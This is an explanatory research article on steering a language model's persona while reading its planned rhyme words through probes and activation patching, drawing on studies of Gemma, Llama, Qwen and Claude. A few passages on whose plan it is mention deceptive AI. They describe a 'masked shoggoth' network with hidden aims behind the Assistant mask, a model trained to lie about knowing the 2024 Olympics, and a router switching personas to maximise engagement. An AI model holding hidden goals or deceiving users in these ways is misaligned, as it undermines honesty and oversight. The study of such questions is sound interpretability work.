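# Steering a language model's persona while reading its internal plans

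## What the experiment is and what question it answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, software picks one, and the cycle repeats with the longer passage. The text usually has a speaker, which in a chat product is by default the Assistant, a helpful character that the developer trained the network to produce. The same network can produce the words of a pirate, a librarian or a villain. Persona steering changes the speaker by altering numbers inside the network without changing the prompt. Researchers have also learned to find, among those numbers, traces of words that the model has not written yet. An experiment that combines the two methods can test whether the model's plans for later words change when the speaker does.

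*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A good second line ends on a rhyme, such as "night". In several large models, a researcher can read information about the coming rhyme from the network's internal state at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. In this experiment, the researcher runs the same prompt again and adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, linked to pirate speech to the internal state. The second line then comes out in a pirate's voice. The question is whether the information at the line break still points to "night", with only the words leading up to it changed, or now points to a different rhyme, such as "fight".

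In this experiment, the simulated speaker is the character whose words the model is producing, either the Assistant or the pirate. The predictor is the network itself, which produces text for any speaker. A plan is an internal signal that represents a word or an outcome before the text reaches it and helps bring it about, whether or not the model has a mind.

### Activations, and three ways to work on them

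A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Each token gets a list of typically thousands of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. The list at one token after one layer is an activation, which papers often call a hidden state and write as $h_{\ell,i}$ for layer $\ell$ and token $i$.

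Layers work by addition. Each one reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the component that fetches information from other tokens, and $m$ comes from a block that processes each token separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. Anything a layer or a researcher adds to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention in these models cannot fetch information from later tokens, so the line break can receive information about "fright" but cannot change what the network computed at "fright". After the last layer, the network turns the sum at the latest token into probabilities for the next one. At the line break, the next token to predict is a small word such as "and", so any information about "night" there is present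 well before the network has to predict "night".

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, so $h_{\ell,i}$ becomes $h_{\ell,i} + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt and the network's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *persona vectors* described patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers commonly compute such a vector as the difference between the average activations with and without the character. Steering also works on plans. *What's the plan?* (2026) added a vector at a single early token, such as the line break, to change a rhyme many tokens later.

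Probing means training a simple classifier to read something from activations. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a table of learned weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ for each candidate word, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ma and Rui trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. If a probe at the line break can identify the coming rhyme word, the activation there contains information about that word, but the network may not use it. For example, attention may have copied the sound of "fright" to the line break without any later layer using the copy.

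Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation to choose the rhyme. The researcher runs the model on a couplet with a different rhyme (the donor run), saves the activation at one layer and token, and copies it over the matching activation in the "fright" run. If the second line now rhymes with the donor's first line, that activation helped to determine the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models that Ma and Rui examined, probes could read rhyme information at the line break, but patching there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models still relied on the last word of the first line. A token and layer where patching redirects the output is a planning site.

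Researchers have published the parts of the experiment separately, persona steering in one group of papers and reading and moving planned words in another.

### Whose plan is it?

Both sides of the dispute behind the experiment agree on the basics of training. A network first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, and predicting people well requires some model of what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which David is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, a network has to represent David's ambition. Further training then selects and refines one of the many characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, distinguish the character from the network. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to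 a network, but think it sensible to attribute them to a character such as David or the Assistant.

One could then say that plans belong to characters too. Marks and colleagues call the purest form of this position the operating system view. In this view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, the Assistant is something like a person inside the simulation, and any goals on display are the Assistant's. They suggest this could mean that "persona submodules" contain the logic for simulating characters, that all goal-directed behavior runs on these submodules, and that there is no independent source of agency. They lean this way mainly because chat training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a human-like character would behave as the developer wants, so reusing the existing machinery for characters is an easier way to fit the data than developing a new agent. One reader who replied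 to the post went further and attributed nearly all agency to the Assistant, with the first phase of training supplying only knowledge and ability.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite an internal feature for holding back one's true thoughts that is active both when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds information and when it processes stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. This supports the claim that the Assistant is built from the same parts as other characters. It is weaker evidence that each character does its own planning, because we would also expect shared parts if a single planner served every character.

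That single planner is the natural reading of the simulator literature, an older line of work that Marks and colleagues draw on. Its central distinction is between a rule and the things the rule governs. The laws of physics govern both rocks and people but have no goals of their own. Likewise, one network can simulate two characters with opposed goals in one scene and drop both when the scene ends. The best argument for placing plans in the predictor comes from stories in which a character's plans fail, such as one where an ambitious villain overlooks a detail and falls. To write that story well, the network has to prepare the fall while the villain is preparing a triumph, so at least some of the planning is not the villain's.

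Rhyme seems to be a mere convention of the same kind. When two lovers in a verse play finish each other's rhymes, the playwright has chosen the words, and within the play the lovers are just talking. On this view, the predictor chooses "night" for the line, and the speaker is one of the facts it considers. Both camps hold that the network produces the characters, but they disagree about where the forward planning happens.

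A third position allows for agency outside the Assistant, and possibly outside any character. In its extreme form, the "masked shoggoth", the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues also describe a milder "router". If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to a new personality when the estimate gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even though no single personality was aiming at it. The research agenda *On the functional self of LLMs* hypothesizes a persistent cluster of values and preferences distinct from both the trained Assistant and the roles a prompt can call up. It considers two rival hypotheses, that the Assistant is the model's self, or that there is no self and the Assistant is one role among many.

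These positions are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying version of Alice, a character who knows about them, or it could switch to Bob, an honest character whose knowledge stops in 2020, when the Olympics come up. The transcript would look the same in both cases. One reader suggested training a probe on a character's deception and checking whether it also detects deception by switching characters, which is similar to comparing plans across speakers.

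Two results suggest that the Assistant may still influence what the model writes when it writes as another speaker. In the first, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text written as the user's turn, in which the user flips a coin to decide between a dice problem, a task the model favors, and a request for help with mass poisoning. Asked to continue the user's sentence about how the coin landed, the model gave 88% probability to the side that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. The bias held across many variants, while the network from before chat training typically stayed near even odds. So the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. This could be because the network itself has absorbed those preferences, as the shoggoth view would have it, or because the Assistant's traits carry over into all of the model's output, which would fit the operating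 system view. Marks and colleagues do not think the result decides between the two.

The second result comes from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026). G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short summaries in 22 personas, then asked the model, in each persona, whether it had written a given text. For the most distinctive personas, such as the pirate and the dragon, the answer correlated with how uncertain the model's predictions on that text were in the persona compared with the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the baseline in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant ranked among the best three of the 23 baselines. These correlations are about recognizing authorship, and G. did not trace the circuit behind them, so they are weak evidence about planning. But they make it risky to treat the unsteered model as having no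 persona, since the Assistant is still present in a run without the pirate vector.

### Three possible results

In another reply to the persona selection post, a commenter complained that much of its evidence could have been presented as a success whatever the results, and asked for predictions made in advance. The couplet experiment allows this because, before running it, a researcher can write down how the possible results would differ.

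Changing the speaker may change what the model plans while the planning mechanism stays the same. In that case, a signal for "fight" would replace the one for "night" at the line break, and the pirate would draw a cutlass in the second line. The signal would appear at the same token and in the same layers, and a probe trained on the Assistant's couplets would still detect it. The key test is patching, which here means copying only the pirate's plan into the Assistant's run. The Assistant should then write a line ending in "fight" in its own polite voice.

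Or the speaker may change only the wording. In that case, the plan at the line break is "night" for both speakers, at about the same strength, and the pirate's line just uses words like "ye" and "the briny deep" before ending on it. Exchanging plans between the two runs would then have little effect on the last word, because the plans are the same.

Each speaker may also have its own planning machinery. The pirate's plan might form at a different token, in different layers or in a different pattern of numbers. A probe trained on the Assistant would then fail on the pirate, even though the pirate's couplets still rhyme. A plan copied from one run into the other would have little effect, because the receiving machinery would not respond to it.

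Separate machinery would strongly support the view that characters do their own planning, while unchanged plans would favor a predictor that settles the rhyme regardless of who is talking. Shared machinery with changed plans would be harder to interpret. A simulator theorist would see one planner that takes the speaker as an input, and a defender of the character view would answer that the plan followed the character, which is what matters for predicting behavior. Agency outside the personas might show up as a plan that keeps serving the Assistant's preferences while the pirate talks. The results may also be mixed, with one answer for rhymes and another for what a character decides to do.

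A rhyme is also a very small plan. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred state. Planning to end a line with "night" meets almost none of that definition. Couplets are useful to study because the planned word is easy to identify and check, but a finding about them would not automatically apply to a model that plans how to win a negotiation.

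### Why changing the prompt cannot decide

Prompting a model to adopt a persona doesn't isolate the persona's effect on the model's plan, because the prompt also changes the text the model processes. Suppose that adding "You are a pirate" before a couplet changes the plan at the line break from "night" to "fight". The new persona may have caused the change, but so may the word "pirate" itself. Attention can carry information from that word directly to the line break, where its associations with ships and swords may favor "fight" regardless of the persona. A longer persona prompt makes this problem worse because it usually includes instructions about content, such as "be fierce" or "talk about the sea", which can change the plan even if the persona has no effect.

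In causal terms the prompt reaches the plan by two routes:

$$\text{change in plan} = \text{effect through the speaker} + \text{direct effect of the added words}$$

The sum is a simplification, since the two terms can interact. The experimenter observes only the left-hand side. Mentioning pirates in a prompt that keeps the Assistant as speaker helps a little, but the network may handle the word differently in a story about "a pirate" than in "you are a pirate". Measurements of personas have the same ambiguity. G. computes a persona's distance from the Assistant by averaging activations under the prompt "You are" followed by the persona's name, so the distance may reflect the name as well as the character.

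Steering with a vector instead of a prompt keeps the tokens identical in both runs up to the line break, so any difference in the plan at that point comes from the vector. The vector is a reasonable substitute for the prompt because, as Marks and colleagues report from earlier work on persona vectors, system prompts and examples of a trait shift a model along the same internal directions that steering uses. A vector can also introduce a topic of its own, for instance if the examples used to build it were full of ships, so the experimenter has to check for that.

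## Choosing a task and a model that has a plan to measure

Comparing plans across speakers requires a model that plans, and a good couplet does not show that a model does. A model can also improvise, writing the second line word by word with no ending in mind and picking a word that rhymes with "fright" and fits the line only when it reaches the last position. The result may read exactly like a line written toward "night" from the start. But an improvising model has no plan at the line break, so the experiment could not test whether a pirate vector changes the plan.

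### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions on a model's internal representation of a word or concept. The representation must cause the model to write that word somewhere after the next token, which the paper calls forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which is called backward planning.

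Their example of a signal that meets only the first condition is "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" for any capital, so the representation has not affected the words leading up to "Austin". By contrast, in a line such as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the words "like a starving" would be odd unless an animal followed.

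A probe cannot establish either condition, because both are about causes. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn a similar definition into a procedure in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for an internal feature that points to a future word, subtract it at an early position, and let the model write the text again. The feature counts as a plan only if the next token changes, at least one word on the way to the target changes, and the target word disappears. They exclude cases where the target already occurs in the prompt, because the feature may only reflect the model's attention to that earlier word. They also exclude cases where the subtraction produces gibberish, because a broken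 model would fail to write the target whether or not the feature was a plan. A persona vector applied too strongly could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

When the speaker changes, one half of a plan may change without the other. If the pirate keeps "night" as the last word but changes the words before it, only the backward half has changed, and an experimenter who measures only the last word would miss this.

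### Why couplets suit the test

A couplet narrows down which later word a model might be planning and where it will fall, whereas in most prose nobody can predict either. The rhyme comes at the end of the second line, and a pronouncing dictionary can check it. *What's the plan?* notes that general principles make the nature and position of the word predictable, but the words immediately before it do not determine it. The model can still choose among several rhymes, such as "night", "light", "sight" and "fight" for "fright", so a speaker could influence the choice without breaking the form.

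Couplets also make it easy to change the plan while holding almost everything else fixed. Replacing "fright" with "fear" at the end of the first line requires a different rhyme but leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. An experimenter can also score the speaker's voice and the rhyme separately, because the voice can show in any word of the second line, while the rhyme comes at the end.

Probes recover much less about upcoming words from ordinary text than from rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, to predict words at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline that uses only word frequency. In their couplets, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, and probes predicted it far better than that baseline did.

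### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, provided the evidence that started this line of work. The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a trained component that re-expresses a network's computation as many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment and many of them readable as a single concept. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with the line about the starving rabbit.

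Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of "rabbit" backward through the features and found an important group of them at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected to find improvisation. Features active at "it" activated features for words with that sound, which in turn activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these candidates then promoted the final word several tokens later.

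To test this account, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the ending changed only when they intervened at the line break, which makes it a planning site. They also found backward planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" and the words before that ending changed too.

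They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem about moonlight that had originally ended with "the peaceful night" instead ended with "the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The feature may therefore represent the idea of the animal as well as the word, so a researcher who scores endings has to decide beforehand whether to count "hare" as a success for "rabbit".

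The 70% figure measures how often a plan inserted at the line break takes effect, not how often the model forms one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. In the other poems, a persona experiment would miss existing plans in the first case and have no plans to compare in the second. The examples are also selected, since their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

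Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot add a persona vector to it or repeat these interventions. They need an open model with the same kind of planning site.

### Rhyme information that large models hold but do not use

Ma and Rui looked for a plan in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. They use the term "planning-compatible representation" where a probe predicts the upcoming rhyme word much better than elsewhere, and "causally active planning site" only where patching changes the rhyme.

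The largest model in every family appears to plan ahead on the first measure. Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme and should, if anything, be the easier place to read it. The line-break probes were more accurate, and in Gemma-3 their lead grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters, or learned weights, to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, they had no clear lead in models of up to 8 billion parameters but did in the largest.

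An unused copy of "fright" at the line break is one possible explanation for a good probe score that doesn't require a plan. Another is that the probe may do the rhyming itself. After training on a thousand couplets, it can learn that lines ending in "fright" tend to lead to "night", and it could then predict the right word from a copy of "fright" alone. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes the general problem that a probe can reconstruct its target from information in the prompt, even if the model never constructed that target.

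Neither explanation applies to patching. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" or "fear", and each also supplies the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". They patched one token and one layer at a time, drew 20 completions for each pair, and counted how many used the donor prompt's rhyme. One successful patch made the model continue the "fright" couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear".

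In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the donor's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on the activation at the rhyme word. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the rhyme word drops sharply while the effect of patching the line break rises. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Gemma-3 treats the comma between the rhyme word and the line break as a separate token, and patching it has almost no effect.

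The other models have no such handoff. The contrast is easiest to see when Ma and Rui patch all layers of a token at once:

| Model | Donor's rhyme after patching the rhyme word | Donor's rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The high rates for the rhyme word are not evidence of planning, because overwriting the early activations at "fright" with those from "fear" is close to editing the prompt. An improvising model, which uses the first line only when it reaches the end of the second, would respond in the same way. Only the last column provides evidence about planning, and only one model in it has a plan that the intervention can change. Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they steered models on a larger set of prompts. A rhyme vector applied at the line break redirected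 85% to 95% of completions in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no effect above noise in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break. An attention layer has several heads that each fetch information separately. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching any one head had no effect, and patching the top three had almost none. Patching the top five, which are all in layers 28 and 30, made 46% of completions take the donor's rhyme.

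A stricter test isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads. In a first run, Ma and Rui replaced only the activation at the rhyme word and recorded what each head then wrote to the line break. In a second run, on the unchanged prompt, they inserted only the recorded outputs of the chosen heads. The five heads' outputs moved 57% of completions, about nine-tenths of the 63% that came from replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Random sets of heads moved none. Adding more heads did not raise the rate, and with 15 it fell to 32%. A researcher who later adds a pirate vector can therefore check these five heads for changes.

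Gemma-3-27B thus meets the first condition for latent planning. Ma and Rui did not test the second, that the words before the rhyme lead up to it, since they scored only rhymes and their prompts fixed the opening words of the line. *What's the plan?* partly fills this gap with a steering-based measure, which indicates that this model does meet the second condition. The distinction matters in practice because Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters completed couplets.

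A more awkward limitation is that Ma and Rui's patching measure counts rhyme families, so it treats "night" and "fight" as the same result. It shows that the line break in Gemma-3-27B controls the sound of the ending, but not whether it also controls the word. It would therefore miss a pirate persona's preference for "fight" over "night". Their probes do target the specific word, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For the persona experiment, a researcher would need to patch between couplets with the same rhyme sound but different final words, and check whether the final word changes. If it doesn't, the plan in this model is only a sound, and changing the persona can affect much less of it.

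### Small models and a correction

Gemma-3-27B is a large model to run many times over, so a small one would be convenient. In April 2026 there seemed to be two. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported that the Haiku result replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have roughly 2 billion and 1 billion parameters. ("Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early commitment that no later layer corrects.)

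The test used four-line poems that stopped just before the last word, as in "And found a hidden passage". The natural last word would rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and added a feature for "around", making this change at one token at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every token but one, where it jumped to 0.457. In the Llama model, a similar intervention raised the probability of "that" to 0.777. The spike at a single position looked just like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

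However, the spike came at the final token of the prompt, directly before the word in question, whereas in Haiku it came at the line break. Jacopin corrected this in a July 2026 revision, reported that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models, and stopped calling the final token a planning site. Jacopin also withdrew readings of rhyme features that were taken from the wrong point in the network.

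An effect at the final token is poor evidence for a plan, because the network computes the next word's probabilities directly from the residual stream there. Adding a vector that favors a particular word, such as "around", at that position will make the word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) checked this with ten random features in Gemma 2 2B. Each raised its own favored word most strongly at the final token, but only to a probability of at most 4 in a million, compared with 0.48 for the real rhyme feature. The size of the effect is therefore specific to the rhyme feature, but random features share its location, which had made it look like planning.

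The second paper also gave the models a fairer chance to plan. Jacopin ended the prompts at the line break, so the model had a whole line to write, and steered at that point. This produced 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder, with models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set from Gemma 2 2B, the steering made "around" the first word of 703 lines out of 720, but the effect did not last. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

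The first count of these lines made steering look slightly successful because it included some lines that simply repeated the injected word or paired it with a rhyme. By that count, 38 of the 720 steered lines ended in the rhyme family of "around", compared with 21 of 720 unsteered ones. When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain "around", the steered total was zero and the unsteered total was 17.

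A persona experiment can have the same problem. If the researcher adds the pirate vector at every token, it also acts on the token just before the rhyme, where it can directly affect the last word. That word could then switch from "night" to "fight" even if the plan at the line break stayed the same, so the finished line alone cannot show that the plan changed.

These interventions all relied on transcoder features, so they could have missed a plan in some other form. Jacopin also patched the activations at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. With every layer patched, 11 of 1,260 lines ended on the donor poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the design could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The patch did transfer some information, since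 33 lines opened with the donor's third-line word, compared with 4 at baseline. The activations at the line break also differed measurably between the poems in a pair. Like Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma 2 2B stores information about the rhyme word at the line break but makes no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

Jacopin concludes that the planning site was "not recovered" in these models, but does not say that the original finding is refuted. This caution seems right, because the patching result covers only one model and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the models Jacopin used. The other model, Llama 3.2 1B, rhymed too rarely on such poems to be tested. Still, the result suggests a different reading of the first paper, in which six other methods, including patching, had failed to redirect the rhyme. Jacopin inferred that those methods could not detect the plan, but a simpler explanation is that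 these models had no plan.

Nainani and colleagues reached a similar view of Gemma 2 2B with a different method. Given the line about the carrot, its chat-trained version answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed their test for planning. Features pointing to "habit" affected the output only at the last step. But the same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1 near the end of the instruction. A feature for "1" was active several tokens earlier. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the sorting rule.

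So a model that plans on one task may improvise on another, and a researcher has to show that the model plans on the exact task used in the experiment. Model size doesn't reliably predict planning either. In the tests by Ma and Rui, neither the 70-billion-parameter Llama nor Gemma-3-12B had a planning site at the line break. *What's the plan?* found that steering there had a pronounced effect in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than both.

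### Finding the site before steering the speaker

Suppose a researcher skips this step and runs the persona experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. A probe at the line break reads the same rhyme with and without the pirate vector, and copying the activation there from the pirate's run into the Assistant's changes nothing. In this model, copying the line-break activation from a "fear" couplet into a "fright" couplet changes the rhyme in only 2% of completions, even with no persona involved. The experiment would therefore have found no difference whether or not the plan depended on the speaker, so the researcher can't conclude from it that the pirate only supplies the wording.

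The same negative result would be informative in Gemma-3-27B, where swapping "fright" and "fear" works in most completions. If that swap changes the rhyme but swapping between speakers changes nothing, the researcher has some reason to think that the two speakers share a plan, at least in its sound.

The exchange between rhymes is a positive control, a test on a case where the effect should appear if the instrument works. Sion asks for such controls, and for enough data to detect a plausible effect, before anyone draws conclusions from not finding one. Sion used a probe to look for information about a path that a model had not chosen, and it scored 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The positive controls had passed, but Sion still did not conclude that the information was absent from the model.

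Gemma-3-27B is currently the best candidate, and Gemma 2 9B is a smaller second choice that Ma and Rui did not test. *What's the plan?* found the effect at the line break in both the base and chat-trained versions of each model. The chat-trained versions suit this experiment, which needs a model whose default speaker is the Assistant. The researcher should still repeat the control on the exact prompts and chat format of the persona experiment, using many more than five pairs of rhymes and including pairs that share a sound but end on different words. The researcher can't infer anything about whose plan it is from a null result with a persona vector until patching at the line break has changed the ending in the unsteered model.

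## Reading the plan while the model runs

Once patching has located a planning site, the researcher needs a way to read the plan there while the pirate vector is on. The available tools output anything from a single score for "night" to a paragraph of English, and the resources they require vary just as widely. Developers built almost all of these tools using unsteered activations. A persona vector changes the activations, so a reading can change even when the plan has not.

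### The linear probe and its offset

A linear probe is the cheapest instrument and shows this problem most clearly. It is quick to train, and each reading costs almost nothing. Apart from a constant, its score for a candidate word is $w \cdot h$, where $w$ holds the learned weights for that word. If the researcher adds the pirate vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ in the layer that the probe reads, the score becomes

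$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

The last term does not contain $h$, so it is the same for every couplet, whatever the model is planning. It is zero only if $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular.

Suppose a probe gives "night" a lead of 2.0 over "fight", which corresponds to a probability of 88% if these are the only two candidates. If $w \cdot v$ is −0.5 for that lead and $\alpha$ is 6, the lead drops by 3 to −1, and the probability of "night" falls to 27%. The pirate persona seems to have changed the plan to "fight". The result would look convincing because the lead would drop by the same amount in every couplet.

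A persona vector can change a rhyme probe's reading. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, but pirates are related to fighting, and a vector strong enough to change the speaker's voice is large, so even a small overlap can matter. Training the probe does little to prevent this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe's direction comes from optimizing classification on the training activations. If those all come from the Assistant's couplets, they contain no examples of the difference between Assistant and pirate, so the probe has not learned to ignore it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) treats steering as a shift in the mean of the residual stream and shows that, under simple statistical assumptions, a linear readout is the best detector of such a shift. A rhyme probe is also a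 linear readout, so it can pick up the shift by accident.

The researcher knows $w$, $\alpha$ and $v$, so the simplest remedy is to calculate the offset and subtract it. This is exact only in the layer where the vector is added, because later layers may amplify or partly cancel it. The researcher can estimate the offset in a later layer by running the probe with and without the vector on prose that has line breaks but no rhymes to plan, then averaging the difference. Couplets are unsuitable for this estimate because, if the pirate really prefers "fight" in every couplet, the average difference includes that preference, and subtracting it would erase the finding.

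Even an exact subtraction can remove a real change in the model's plan, because the equation is the same whether the pirate vector changed the plan or only distorted the reading. The model's later layers also read the activation along particular directions, and if one of those directions overlaps with $v$, the vector actually pushes the model toward "fight".

Another remedy is to retrain the probe on steered runs, using the words the pirate wrote as labels. If the training data also includes the Assistant's couplets, the probe must fit both speakers with one set of weights. But this no longer tests whether a probe trained only on the Assistant works on the pirate. And if the pirate nearly always answers "fright" with "fight", the retrained probe can score well by detecting the speaker and the rhyme sound, without reading any plan. Its accuracy therefore needs to beat a guess based on each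 speaker's most common endings.

The most reliable remedy is to change the plan and see whether the text changes to match. Hanna and Ameisen show why this is necessary even without a persona vector. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained small neural networks to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. For Llama-3 8B, these probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) in almost every layer. They then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the continuations in every model they patched, and most continuations kept their original animal.

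### Moving the rhyme and checking the words before it

*What's the plan?* bases its measurements on interventions and applies them to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer from one rhyme family to another, for example from "-ing" to "-ight", it uses 85 first lines from each family and computes

$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}})$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation at the same token, either the last word of the line or the line break. The researchers add $s$ at that one token and let the model write the second line.

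The forward measure is the share of second lines that end in the new rhyme family. It is calculated from 1,000 couplets for each pair of families and compared with how often the model rhymes correctly without steering. When the vector was applied at the last word of the first line, most models used the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhyme. Applying it at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

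The backward measure tests whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. One second line reads "And stood for years, enduring every trick", after a first line that ends in "brick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model for the last word again. Nothing in the prompt now calls for a rhyme, so if the model still tends to choose "trick" or a word that rhymes with it, the earlier words in the line must have led to it. In all 23 models this happened more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from lines written for other rhymes. The models recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered ones. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

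At each token of the second line, a finer measure compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the rhyme vector. It counts the tokens where the most likely word changes or where the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds 1. The earliest such token shows where the plan begins to affect the wording.

This method doesn't need a separately trained component, and in the most capable models a few example lines are enough to build the vector, but it does require generating thousands of couplets. The result is also less specific than a probe's. It is an average that shows whether a plan at a given token can be changed, so researchers can't use it to determine that the model plans to end a particular couplet with "night".

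The paper also partly answers whether the line break in Gemma 3 27B controls the word or only its sound. The researchers built vectors for "night" and "light", which rhyme, from a few prompts that strongly favored one word or the other. They then steered at the line break after a line ending in "tight" and sampled 500 completions. The vectors changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than they had on rhyme families. So the larger model's line break seems to influence the choice of word, but the documented test uses a single prompt. A persona experiment about "night" and "fight" would need many more prompts.

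A pirate vector complicates all of these measures. It changes the wording throughout the second line, so the KL divergence between pirate and Assistant would be high even if both had the same plan. The researcher should instead compare the pirate with and without a rhyme vector. The backward measure needs a separate chance level for each speaker, because "sea" is a likely word in a line about the ocean whether or not the model planned it. The researcher should also turn the pirate vector off while the model fills in the missing word, so that the result depends only on the line.

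### Features for planned words and sounds

Transcoder features can reveal a model's plan for a single couplet. In Hanna and Ameisen's clearest example, which is prose rather than poetry, Qwen3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". "An" is correct only because the next word will be "accountant", so the model needs some information about the profession before it can choose the article.

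A feature counts as a planning feature if it is active at "is" and either it raises the probability of the planned word (or the word's beginning) or the word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Sentences that called for "a" barely changed, probably because "a" is the model's default. Multiplying random features did not help.

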